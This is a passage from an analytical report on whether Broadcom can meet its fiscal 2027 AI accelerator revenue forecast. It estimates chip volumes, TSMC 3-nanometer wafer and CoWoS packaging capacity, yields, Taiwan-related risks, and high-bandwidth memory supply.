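Most of the chips Broadcom ships in fiscal 2027 will be newer than Ironwood. Anthropic's 5 gigawatts, for example, will use the next generation, TPU 8i, which has more memory and bandwidth. Tan said power per chip rises with each generation, so the low case below assumes 1.6 kilowatts per chip, about 50% more than Ironwood. The high case uses Ironwood's power per chip and assumes that the customers' full 10 gigawatts ship for $115 billion. Both cases assume that the other customers' XPUs use as much power as a TPU.

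| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per gigawatt | $20 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Power per accelerator | 1.6 kW | 1.1 kW |
| Accelerators per gigawatt | 625,000 | 920,000 |
| Accelerators in $100 billion | 3.1 million | 8.0 million |
| Accelerators in $115 billion | 3.6 million | 9.2 million |
| Average price of an XPU, at the August split | $23,000 | $9,000 |

The original $100 billion forecast therefore stands for roughly 3 million to 8 million accelerators, and the September outlook for 3.6 million to 9.2 million. The $9,000 price in the last row seems low for a package with several large processor dies and a growing amount of expensive memory, so the high case is probably too high.

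A survey by Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, provides a separate check. *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that Kuo found in November that Google had cut its 2027 plans for the Broadcom-designed TPU 8i series by about 1 million chips, or around 20%. This implies that Google planned about 5 million before the cut and 4 million after it. OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would add between 0.8 million and 1.2 million accelerators, for a total of about 5 million, not counting Broadcom's shipments of Ironwood or its shipments to Meta and the unnamed customers.

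Kuo's figures come from his contacts in the supply chain, not from Google or Broadcom, and presumably cover the calendar year. They still make the low case look somewhat too low. Five or six million accelerators would draw between 5.5 and 10 gigawatts, depending on the power per chip, a range that overlaps with the 6 to 8 gigawatts estimated from revenue.

At the average prices in the table, a million fewer chips would reduce Broadcom's revenue by $9 billion to $23 billion. The loss could be greater, because Kuo said the cut fell mainly on a more expensive version, the 8i Max. He also expected Google to take more of the TPU 8t series, which it develops with the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Tan had acknowledged in June that Google would use other suppliers for part of its program.

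However, Broadcom had more demand than supply in September, and Anthropic uses the same TPU series. Broadcom might be able to sell Anthropic the chips that Google no longer wants, provided that Anthropic has somewhere to install them. The cut would then change who receives the accelerators without reducing their number by much.

### The path from quarter to quarter

Gigawatts are a poor test of whether the forecast is realistic, because the number depends so much on the assumed price. Quarterly revenue is a better test. Broadcom reported AI revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended in August and forecast $21.7 billion for the quarter that ended on 1 November. The actual figure, due on 9 December, may be slightly higher, since AI revenue exceeded the forecast for the May quarter by $0.1 billion and the forecast for the August quarter by $0.7 billion.

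| Quarter of fiscal 2026 | AI revenue | Growth from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First, to 1 February | $8.4 billion | |
| Second, to 3 May | $10.8 billion | 29% |
| Third, to 2 August | $16.7 billion | 54% |
| Fourth, to 1 November | $21.7 billion (forecast) | 30% |

If AI revenue stayed at $21.7 billion a quarter throughout fiscal 2027, the year's total would be $86.8 billion. Broadcom needs growth of about 6% a quarter to reach $100 billion, and between 11% and 12% to reach $115 billion. Both rates are far below its growth in any quarter of fiscal 2026.

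The forecast looked much harder to meet when Tan made it in March. Broadcom then expected $10.7 billion of AI revenue for the May quarter, which would have had to grow by about 20% in each of the next six quarters to reach $100 billion in fiscal 2027. If revenue for the November quarter is close to its forecast, two quarters of faster growth would provide most of the required increase in quarterly revenue.

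Broadcom's suppliers must already have delivered enough parts for about $87 billion of AI chips a year. If prices and the mix of products stayed the same, which they won't exactly, suppliers would have to increase deliveries by roughly 15% to meet the original forecast and by about a third to meet the September outlook. New XPUs contain more memory and cost more, so part of the revenue growth could come from higher prices instead of more accelerators. But a newer chip may also need more silicon, memory and substrate area than the one it replaces.

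Tan also doesn't expect steady growth. He said in June that shipments in 2027 would be concentrated in the second half. If AI revenue stayed at $21.7 billion in each of the first two quarters, it would have to grow by 38% in each of the last two to reach $115 billion. The final quarter would then bring in almost $42 billion, compared with less than $34 billion under steady growth. This late surge would require suppliers to deliver parts at nearly twice the November rate by the autumn of 2027, and a week's delay at the end of the year would move about $3 billion of revenue into fiscal 2028.

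The outlook for 2028 makes faster growth late in fiscal 2027 more likely. If Broadcom grew steadily to $115 billion in fiscal 2027, its growth would have to speed up to about 23% a quarter to reach $230 billion in fiscal 2028. A faster second half of 2027 would lower the growth rate needed in 2028.

On 9 December, Broadcom will probably also forecast its AI revenue for the first quarter of fiscal 2027. With steady growth, about $23 billion would match the $100 billion forecast and about $24 billion would match the $115 billion outlook. Broadcom could still reach either total after a lower first-quarter number, but it would have to deliver more of the year's chips in the last two quarters.

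## Leading-edge wafers from TSMC

TSMC makes the processor dies for Broadcom's XPUs. It also makes Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's accelerators and Apple's processors, often in the same factories. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double in fiscal 2027, so it needs many more wafers from TSMC, which already cannot meet its customers' demand.

### The processes behind the current chips

TSMC equips each factory, or fab, for one or two generations of technology. Broadcom therefore depends on TSMC's capacity for the processes its chips use, and spare capacity for older ones does not help.

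In September, Tan discussed Google's Ironwood and TPU 8i, OpenAI's Jalapeño and Meta's MTIA accelerators without naming the manufacturing process for any of them. Reuters reported in February 2025 that TSMC would make OpenAI's first chip with its 3-nanometer process, and industry analysts generally assume that Ironwood uses it too. Meta disclosed that its first two MTIA chips used 7-nanometer and 5-nanometer processes. Broadcom plans to deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027, according to StatementDog, and they may not all use the same process.

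The timing of the TPU 8i, the main product of fiscal 2027, suggests that it is made on a 3-nanometer process. Broadcom began production shipments of the chip in the quarter that ended on 2 August. A leading-edge wafer spends about four months in the fab, and packaging and testing take another month or two, so TSMC must have started the first of these wafers early in 2026. Its 2-nanometer process had entered volume production only in the last quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, 2-nanometer chips still brought in only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Broadcom's forecast for fiscal 2027 therefore probably depends mostly on 3-nanometer wafers.

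### Why another foundry could not help in time

Samsung and Intel also make leading-edge chips for other companies, but a chip's layout works only on the process it was designed for. Foundries have different rules for the size and spacing of every feature, and their transistors differ in speed and power use. To move a chip to another foundry, engineers can reuse its logical description, but they have to place and wire its billions of transistors again and check that every signal still arrives on time.

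Broadcom's SerDes and the circuits that connect to the memory are especially hard to move to another manufacturing process, because their behavior depends on the electrical details of the one they were designed for. After redesigning them, Broadcom would need new masks, trial wafers and probably a round of corrections, and the customer would have to approve the new chip. This usually takes well over a year. For an XPU to ship by 31 October 2027, its wafer has to enter the fab by about May, so a move that began in December 2026 would finish too late.

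Reuters reported in September 2024 that Broadcom had tested Intel's 18A process, an alternative to TSMC's, and found it unready for volume production. In March 2025, Reuters reported that Broadcom was testing it again. The chip-industry site SemiWiki says TSMC's 3-nanometer process has "ZERO competition" among contract chipmakers. That is one writer's opinion, but the shortage supports it, since customers with a good substitute would have less reason to wait. Some customers have begun to spread their orders, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*.

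When Timothy Arcuri asked Tan in June about getting extra wafers, he also asked whether Broadcom was starting to consider other foundries. In the MarketBeat transcript, Tan answered only the question about supply, and neither man brought up other foundries again in the follow-up. Tan's answer gave investors no reason to count on a second source. He may have had nothing to announce, or may not have wanted to discuss a rival of TSMC in public.

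### From accelerators to wafers

A standard formula gives the approximate number of dies on a wafer:

Dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by S. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, where rectangles do not fit into a circle.

For a 300-millimeter wafer and an 800-square-millimeter die, the first term is 88.4 and the second is 23.6, which leaves about 65 dies. Broadcom does not publish its die sizes, but 800 square millimeters is a reasonable assumption for a large accelerator because the machines that print the pattern can expose at most 858 square millimeters at once.

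Defects then ruin some of the 65. If they fall at random, the share of perfect dies is e^(−DS), where D is the number of serious defects per unit of area. With one defect per 10 square centimeters, 45% of dies this large would be perfect, and with half as many defects, 67% would be. Designers can add spare circuits so that a die with a small flaw still works. The table uses yields from 50% to 80%.

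Google describes Ironwood as having two processor dies, and the table assumes two for every XPU. The low and high cases use the earlier estimates of the number of accelerators for $115 billion of revenue. The middle case uses 5.5 million, close to the number implied by Ming-Chi Kuo's survey of Google's suppliers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in fiscal 2027 | 3.6 million | 5.5 million | 9.2 million |
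| Yield | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Good dies per wafer | 52 | 42 | 32 |
| Wafers for the year | 140,000 | 260,000 | 570,000 |
| Wafers per month | 12,000 | 22,000 | 47,000 |

The original $100 billion forecast would require about 13% fewer wafers in each case. An XPU with four large dies would require twice as many wafers. The table leaves out smaller dies in the package and all of Broadcom's networking chips. Networking probably needs fewer wafers for each dollar of revenue, since Kirsten Spears said in June that it had much higher margins than XPUs.

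#### Broadcom's share of TSMC's output

TSMC does not publish its capacity for each process, but it can be estimated from sales. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, and 3-nanometer chips made up 33% of wafer revenue, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October earnings call on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Wafers probably make up about 85% of total revenue, because TSMC expected advanced packaging to contribute a low-teens percentage in 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC therefore sold about $13 billion of 3-nanometer wafers in the quarter.

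Common industry estimates put the price of such a wafer at $20,000 to $25,000. At those prices, TSMC was selling between 175,000 and 220,000 wafers a month, or 2.1 million to 2.6 million a year. Broadcom's XPUs would take 10% to 12% of the annual total in the middle case and 22% to 27% in the high case. Even if TSMC's real output were only 150,000 a month, the middle case would take about 14%.

Broadcom already receives some of these wafers. If it needed about half as many in fiscal 2026 as it will in fiscal 2027, then in the middle case it would need 130,000 more, or 5% to 6% of TSMC's current 3-nanometer output. TSMC could plausibly supply that increase without a large new factory, provided that Nvidia and others do not buy the same wafers.

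The calculation also shows why the cost of wafers is a minor obstacle. In the middle case, Broadcom would pay $5 billion to $6.5 billion for the wafers in $84 billion of XPUs. A 10% price rise would cost it roughly $600 million, whereas losing 10% of the wafers could cost it more than $8 billion of revenue.

### What TSMC has said about the shortage

In January 2026, TSMC's managers said its wafer supply limited AI more than electric power did, because the big cloud companies had planned their power five or six years ahead. By June, the gap between demand and supply had widened. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, as telling reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck." Wei called that year's growth in demand "insane."

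TSMC was more specific in October. After checking customers' finances, data center progress and access to power, it said that demand still exceeded supply, as 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported for the South Korean outlet iNews24. It also expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 reports that Wei was less definite, saying that customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, so he could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink. On either account, TSMC expects a shortage for most or all of Broadcom's fiscal 2027.

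TSMC has an interest in describing demand as strong, particularly when investors are nervous. Asian chip stocks were falling on the day of the October call. On 23 November, after renewed doubts about AI, Taiwan's premier invited business leaders to a meeting intended to support confidence in the economy. Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president who also chairs Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, said there that short-term swings had not changed the industry's growth. According to the headline of DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026), advanced capacity was still short of demand.

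TSMC's spending is better evidence, because it will lose money on idle factories. It invested $40.9 billion in 2025 and in January planned up to $56 billion for 2026, according to Longport. In July it raised the plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion to speed up investment in 2-nanometer production and advanced packaging, according to S&P Global (2026). TSMC kept that range in October and said it would spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. Goldman Sachs forecasts that it will spend $85 billion in 2027, and UBS forecasts $90 billion.

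#### How soon the new capacity arrives

Most of this money will produce wafers too late for fiscal 2027. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, a report on the April call, says a fab takes two to three years to build and expected supply to stay tight for about three years. When Tan made his claim in March 2026, it was too late to start building a new fab for 2027, so Broadcom could only reserve part of the output from factories that existed or were well under way.

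In October, TSMC gave these dates for its main additions, according to 张. The last column assumes that a wafer must enter the fab by about May 2027 for Broadcom to ship the finished XPU by the end of October.

| Addition | TSMC's schedule | Likely help for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Converting 5-nanometer equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometer production | Under way | Yes |
| New 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan | Volume production in the first half of 2027 | A little, if it starts early |
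| Second Arizona fab, 3-nanometer | Volume production in the third quarter of 2027 | Almost none |
| Another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan | Volume production in the first half of 2028 | None |
| Second fab in Japan, 3-nanometer | Volume production in 2028 | None |
| 2-nanometer fabs in Taiwan | Annual capacity to more than double in 2027 | Mostly indirect |

TSMC's 2-nanometer fabs help indirectly, because phone and computer chips that move to the newer process free up 3-nanometer capacity. TSMC is also trying to get more wafers out of its existing fabs. These measures matter most for Broadcom's 2027 target, but they are harder for outsiders to track than a fab opening.

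TSMC said in October that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. It plans to concentrate future growth on advanced processes, so capacity for those should grow faster than the total. But it said that equipment was in short supply, so a larger budget does not guarantee that new fabs will open sooner.

#### A different tone inside Broadcom

Another Broadcom manager, Natarajan Ramachandran, spoke less confidently than Tan. He is a marketing director in the division that makes optical signal processors. In late March 2026, about three weeks after Tan's claim, Reuters reported that he had told reporters in Taipei that TSMC was reaching the limits of its capacity and had become a bottleneck that year.

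Both men could have been right, because Ramachandran was describing a shortage across the industry and Tan was describing what Broadcom had reserved. A company can have all the wafers it planned for and still struggle to get more when its customers raise their orders. Tan's remarks in September came closer to Ramachandran's warning. He admitted that demand exceeded the 2027 outlook, and said that he had checked the 2028 outlook against Broadcom's supply of substrates, memory and leading-edge wafers.

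### How TSMC divides scarce wafers

Wei told shareholders in June that he would keep prices stable, as Morales (2026) reported for the technology site Tom's Hardware. In most markets, a seller facing this much demand would raise prices until some buyers dropped out. TSMC instead has to ration part of its output in other ways, which partly supports Tan's remark that supply is not only a matter of money.

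Wccftech quotes Wei as saying, "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers." TSMC plans capacity with its customers, and with the companies that buy from them, years before production. It then makes its own estimate of how much they will need. In October, Wei said TSMC had sent teams to the United States to see how far data centers had progressed and whether they would have power.

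TSMC does not publish how many wafers each customer receives, or how it divides them when orders exceed output. It might cut every order by the same percentage, or first serve those who committed earliest. The planning process probably favors large customers with steady designs and early commitments, such as Nvidia, Apple and Broadcom. Broadcom benefits because its customers share their plans two to four years ahead, but the inspections could hurt it. If TSMC's staff found that a site for Anthropic's TPUs was running late, TSMC would have good reason to plan fewer wafers for those chips.

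TSMC also has little reason to prefer an XPU to a GPU. It makes both, so it can earn money from AI whichever one a data center installs. Broadcom cannot assume that TSMC will protect Broadcom's share of wafers if Nvidia asks for more.

Weak phone sales could ease the competition for wafers. Smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, compared with 68% for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips. Wei said that rising component prices were hurting consumer products and that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027. Broadcom's extra 130,000 wafers are a small enough part of 3-nanometer output that a modest fall in phone orders could free enough capacity to make them, but every other maker of AI chips would want that capacity too.

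Google's reported cut of about 1 million TPU 8i chips would free roughly 47,000 wafers in the middle case, but Broadcom could use them for another customer only if TSMC let it keep the allocation. Any extra TPU 8t chips that Google orders from MediaTek would need wafers too.

### The risk of relying on Taiwan

Late in 2026, TSMC still did all its 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer volume production in Taiwan, so nearly every advanced XPU die for fiscal 2027 will come from there. A contract offers little protection if an earthquake or a war stops production.

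Earthquakes are the most familiar danger. After one struck near Tainan in January 2025, TSMC had to scrap some wafers and estimated its losses at NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million), but its factories recovered quickly. TSMC's 3-nanometer production is centered in Tainan, and both of the new 3-nanometer fabs planned for Taiwan will be there too, so the expansion will make Broadcom more dependent on a single city.

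A loss that is small for TSMC can be large for Broadcom. Suppose an earthquake ruined 10,000 wafers of XPU dies. At $20,000 to $25,000 each, the wafers would be worth at most $250 million to TSMC. In the middle case, they would have yielded about 210,000 accelerators, worth about $3.2 billion in sales to Broadcom. Broadcom might recover most of those sales later, but if the earthquake struck after May, there would be no time to replace the wafers before its fiscal year ended.

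A Chinese blockade or attack is less likely in any one year but would do far more damage. Broadcom's two months of inventory would run out quickly, and no other foundry could replace TSMC's output. Taiwan also imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could shut the factories without damaging them. TSMC's managers said in January that when they considered power for the AI industry, their first concern was Taiwan's electricity supply.

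Trade measures are more likely to change prices than to stop deliveries. In January 2026, the United States and Taiwan announced an agreement under which Taiwanese chipmakers that build American factories can import a certain quantity of chips free of some tariffs. Export controls threaten volume more directly, because they could prevent TSMC from making accelerators for a Chinese company. If ByteDance is one of Broadcom's two unnamed customers, its orders are at risk. The exposure looks small, since the two customers together had ordered $6 billion of products by June, about 5% of the fiscal 2027 outlook.

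#### How far Arizona changes this

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometer chips, a version of its 5-nanometer generation. The second will make 3-nanometer chips, but wafers that enter it in the third quarter of 2027 cannot become finished XPUs by 31 October. They could add to supply in fiscal 2028, although some would probably still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

Taiwan will remain the center of production after that. TSMC plans 13 more fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. It expects a significant share of its 2-nanometer capacity to be in the United States eventually, but production abroad costs more. TSMC forecasts that its overseas fabs will reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the next few years, up from nearly 2 in 2026.

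Wei said in October that TSMC was also considering sites in Texas. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that this could include working with Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project. Wei said TSMC would have to operate any shared plant and that talks were continuing. With two years of construction, even a fab that TSMC approved in December 2026 would open only after Broadcom's fiscal 2028 ended.

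## Advanced packaging

Broadcom can't use a working processor die until it is connected to memory. TSMC usually does this work too, but by mid-2026 it was short of capacity for it. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) quotes C.C. Wei as telling analysts in July that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth."

### Why one chip is not enough

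Engineers have to divide any accelerator larger than the 858-square-millimeter exposure limit among several dies. Tan has described Broadcom's XPUs progressing from one large die to two and then four. The dies must exchange data almost as quickly as if they were a single chip.

Each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has more than a thousand data connections, and an ordinary circuit board has no room for so many wires. Sending data over several centimeters also takes more time and power than sending it over a few millimeters. Designers therefore put the stacks within millimeters of the processor and connect them with much finer wiring than a normal substrate can carry.

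### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate," which is also the order of assembly. TSMC first makes many interposers side by side on a 300-millimeter wafer. Each interposer is a thin layer of very fine wiring that will lie under the dies. In the original version, the interposer is silicon, with copper-filled holes that carry power and signals through it.

Machines then place tested processor dies and HBM stacks face down on each interposer. Heat melts tiny solder bumps to bond the parts, and resin fills the gaps to hold them in place. TSMC grinds the back of the wafer until the copper shows, adds larger bumps, and cuts the wafer into modules. TSMC or an outside packaging firm mounts each module on a substrate, attaches a lid to spread the heat, and tests the finished package.

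There are three main variants:

- CoWoS-S has a one-piece silicon interposer. Nvidia's H100 GPU is a well-known example, with an 814-square-millimeter processor and six memory stacks around it, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.
- CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. It costs less, but its wiring is coarser.
- CoWoS-L also has a polymer interposer, with small silicon bridges inside it where neighboring parts need the finest wiring. It suits the largest packages, because big pieces of silicon are fragile and hard to make.

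Capacity estimates usually combine all three, although their production lines are not fully interchangeable.

### Fewer packages from each wafer

The industry measures interposers in multiples of the largest area a lithography tool can print in one exposure. Two 800-square-millimeter processor dies and eight memory stacks of about 120 square millimeters each cover 2,560 square millimeters. With gaps between them, they need an interposer of about 3.3 exposures. Four such dies with the same memory cover 4,160 square millimeters and nearly fill an interposer of five exposures.

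The formula for counting dies on a wafer is inaccurate for pieces this large, so counting whole squares is better. Suppose 294 millimeters of the wafer's 300-millimeter diameter are usable. A square interposer with the area of 3.3 exposures is 53 millimeters wide, and the wafer holds 16 of them, in rows of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2. At five exposures, the interposer is 65.5 millimeters wide, and the wafer holds 12, in rows of 2, 4, 4 and 2.

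| Interposer size | Area | Interposers per wafer | Wafers for 1 million packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 exposures | 2,831 mm² | 16 | 63,000 |
| 5 exposures | 4,290 mm² | 12 | 83,000 |
| 5.5 exposures | 4,719 mm² | 9 | 111,000 |
| 9 exposures | 7,722 mm² | 5 | 200,000 |

A customer that orders the same number of accelerators but moves from 3.3 to 5 exposures per interposer therefore needs a third more packaging capacity. The number of interposers that fit on a wafer also drops in steps. At five exposures, 12 square interposers only just fit, and making each one 10% larger reduces the number to 9.

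张 reports that by October 2026 TSMC was already producing packages the size of five lithography exposures in volume and was developing packages the size of 9 and 14. If XPUs also move to larger packages, Broadcom's need for packaging will grow faster than its shipments.

### How much capacity TSMC has

TSMC publishes neither its CoWoS capacity nor its customers' shares of it. When an analyst asked for the 2026 capacity plan in October 2025, TSMC's managers declined to give numbers, according to a summary by VectorShift. In May 2026, TSMC forecast that capacity would grow by more than 80% a year on average between 2022 and 2027.

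Outsiders estimate TSMC's CoWoS capacity from equipment orders, building plans and conversations with suppliers. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gave a range of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for 2026. In July, Mizuho Securities raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimated 130,000 for the end of the year.

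Those numbers are close together, but earlier forecasts were much lower. Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, written when the 2025 figure was still an estimate, predicted only 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month in 2026.

*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), published in July, attributes its figure to "market chatter". TrendForce expects TSMC to expand by more than 60% by 2027, which would raise capacity from 130,000 wafers a month to about 210,000. AsiaAI.FYI gives a target of 260,000 by 2028.

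These estimates are less independent than they look. TrendForce took its 2026 range from a Taiwanese newspaper, which was reporting institutional investors' views. Longport's series matches the others, but it repeats the same July rumor from unnamed suppliers. The research institute Epoch AI explains its method more fully than most. It takes year-end figures from SemiWiki and TrendForce and assumes steady growth between them, so its results can be no more reliable than those figures.

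#### Whether the shortage is easing

In June, TrendForce reported that demand exceeded supply by about 20%, and that investors expected the gap to shrink to 10% by the end of 2026 and further in 2027. Later reports are less encouraging. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still in short supply late in the third quarter. In late October, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware) repeated an account that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by 20%, which TSMC had not confirmed.

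These reports don't contradict the forecast, since a 10% gap would still leave some customers short. Packaging may become less of a problem in 2027 even as wafers become scarcer, because a packaging line takes less time to build than a fab. But suppliers need seven to nine months to deliver packaging equipment, so machines that TSMC orders in December 2026 will arrive between July and September 2027, too late to help much with the XPUs that Broadcom has to ship by the end of October.

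The reported price increase would matter little to Broadcom. TSMC's revenue from all packaging suggests that a CoWoS wafer costs less than $20,000. At 16 interposers per wafer, a 20% rise would add at most $250 to the cost of an accelerator that sells for about $15,000.

### Broadcom's share

Nvidia is by far the largest customer. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of the total. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's capacity for all customers' 2025 chips was only about 600,000 wafers.

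AMD's demand for CoWoS is growing fastest. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* estimates this demand at 130,000 wafers in 2026 and 530,000 in 2027, which would increase AMD's share of total demand from 9% to 20%. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) attributes the forecast of this shift to Morgan Stanley. The percentages imply total demand of about 1.4 million wafers in 2026 and 2.65 million in 2027.

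Estimates for Broadcom are older. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Broadcom to use about 150,000 wafers in 2026, or 15% of a total then forecast at 1 million. Analysts have since raised the total, so the share is a better guide than the number of wafers.

#### What the revenue requires

Comparing that share with Broadcom's needs calls for an estimate of the capacity available for fiscal 2027. Epoch AI allows eight weeks between packaging and a finished product, so TSMC and other firms would have to package the year's XPUs between September 2026 and August 2027. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 200,000 a month at the end of 2027, it can process about 1.7 million wafers in that period. TrendForce also reports 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at outside firms, which would bring the industry's total to around 2.4 million.

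The table uses the earlier estimates of how many accelerators $115 billion of AI revenue represents, and assumes that 98% of packages work.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in fiscal 2027 | 3.6 million | 5.5 million | 9.2 million |
| CoWoS wafers, at 16 interposers each | 230,000 | 350,000 | 590,000 |
| Share of industry capacity | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| CoWoS wafers, at 12 interposers each | 310,000 | 470,000 | 780,000 |
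| Share of industry capacity | 13% | 19% | 33% |

In the middle case with the smaller interposer, Broadcom would need almost exactly the 15% share that Morgan Stanley once estimated. That share would provide 360,000 wafers, enough for about 5.6 million accelerators. With the larger interposer, the same number of wafers would be enough for only about 4.2 million, so Broadcom would have to win a bigger share or ship fewer chips. As with wafers, meeting the original $100 billion forecast would take 13% less packaging capacity.

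Packaging looks like a tighter constraint than wafers because, in the middle case, Broadcom's XPUs would take 15% to 19% of the industry's packaging but 10% to 12% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output. Both shares are plausible for one of TSMC's largest customers, though AMD's expected growth alone would absorb about a third of the packaging capacity the industry adds in 2027.

Allocations can also change during the year. According to Chen's September report, TSMC was adjusting them as major customers changed their orders, while Nvidia and Apple still held most of its advanced process and packaging capacity. Tan did not include packaging in his list of secured components in March, and he did not mention it in September either.

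### Ways around the shortage

Broadcom can send more of the work to its outside packaging firms. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's partners in that business were expanding in July. These firms have long mounted finished modules on substrates. Bonding dies to an interposer is harder, and a customer has to approve each new production line before shipping chips from it. Outsourcing is still the alternative most likely to help in fiscal 2027, because it needs the fewest changes to the chip.

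#### Intel's EMIB

Intel's process, EMIB, uses small silicon bridges instead of a large interposer. The bridges sit in the substrate under the edges of neighboring dies, so the size of the package doesn't depend on how many interposers fit on a wafer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to improve the power supply.

When Arthur Lai, an analyst at Macquarie, told Wei in July that EMIB-T was gaining ground, Wei welcomed it, saying that extra packaging capacity elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers, which are most of its business. By October he sounded more competitive. He said he believed only TSMC was producing packages of five exposures in volume, and he did not directly answer whether TSMC would take over if a rival failed to deliver.

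EMIB is unlikely to be a practical fallback for an XPU that Broadcom designed for CoWoS. Engineers would have to rearrange the die's connections, design a new substrate, and test the package again for heat and warping. EMIB also requires a larger, more complicated substrate, and substrates are already scarce.

#### Panels instead of wafers

TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a square panel. According to industry reports, the first panels will be 310 millimeters wide. A panel that size has only 36% more area than a wafer, but it would hold nine interposers the size of nine exposures each, while a wafer holds five, because less space is wasted at the panel's edges.

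TSMC is speeding up its work on CoPoS (Chen, 2026, *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*). TrendForce reports that TSMC is targeting mid-2027 for pilot production and 2028 to 2029 for full-scale production, with an Nvidia chip as the first product. CoPoS will therefore add nothing to Broadcom's supply in fiscal 2027 and probably little in fiscal 2028.

#### Stacking the processor dies

In December 2024, Broadcom announced 3.5D XDSiP, its own technology for stacking processor dies, and said it would begin production shipments in February 2026. The technology joins two dies face to face with dense copper connections, so designers can fit more silicon into the same area.

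Stacking reduces the need for larger interposers but does not replace CoWoS. The leading product in Broadcom's announcement had four computing dies, another die for moving data in and out, and six memory stacks, and still used TSMC's CoWoS to connect them. Stacked dies are also harder to cool, and the extra bonding step can ruin good parts.

Blayne Curtis asked Tan in September whether any XPU would use Broadcom's Singapore plant, and mentioned replacements for CoWoS. In StatementDog's transcript, Tan replied only that the plant would make substrates. His answer gives no reason to count the plant as extra CoWoS capacity.

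### What a failed or late package costs

By the time packaging starts, Broadcom has already committed to buying the most expensive parts. If a joint fails after bonding, workers usually cannot remove the other components and reuse them. A single fault can therefore waste two good processor dies and eight memory stacks.

CoWoS yields are above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). At 98%, Broadcom would lose about 110,000 packages while making 5.5 million good ones. The lost packages would contain 900,000 memory stacks and 220,000 processor dies, which is the number of good dies from about 5,300 wafers. At a 90% yield, Broadcom would lose 610,000 packages, containing almost 5 million memory stacks.

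High yields are harder to maintain as packages grow. If TSMC placed each part correctly 99.8% of the time, a package with 10 parts would have a yield of 98%, and one with 20 parts 96%. Wei said in October that yields on the five-exposure packages were very good, but a new XPU can still have problems that an established product doesn't. TSMC might compensate Broadcom for its own mistakes, but it couldn't replace the lost memory if none was available.

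A packaging delay destroys no parts, but it can cost more revenue than a failure that does. In the middle case, a month without packaging would hold up about 460,000 accelerators, worth roughly $7 billion. The dies and about 3.7 million memory stacks could stay safely in storage, but Broadcom would still have to pay for any parts covered by its unconditional purchase commitments. If the delay came in August 2027, most of those accelerators would ship after the fiscal year ended.

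## High-bandwidth memory

Each packaged XPU needs about eight stacks of HBM. Only three companies make HBM in large volumes: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They have already sold most or all of the HBM they expect to make in 2027. Broadcom probably needs a larger share of that output than of TSMC's wafers or packaging.

### Why memory speed limits AI

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of DRAM, the working memory in every computer and phone. Even HBM can't supply data as fast as an accelerator running a language model can process it.

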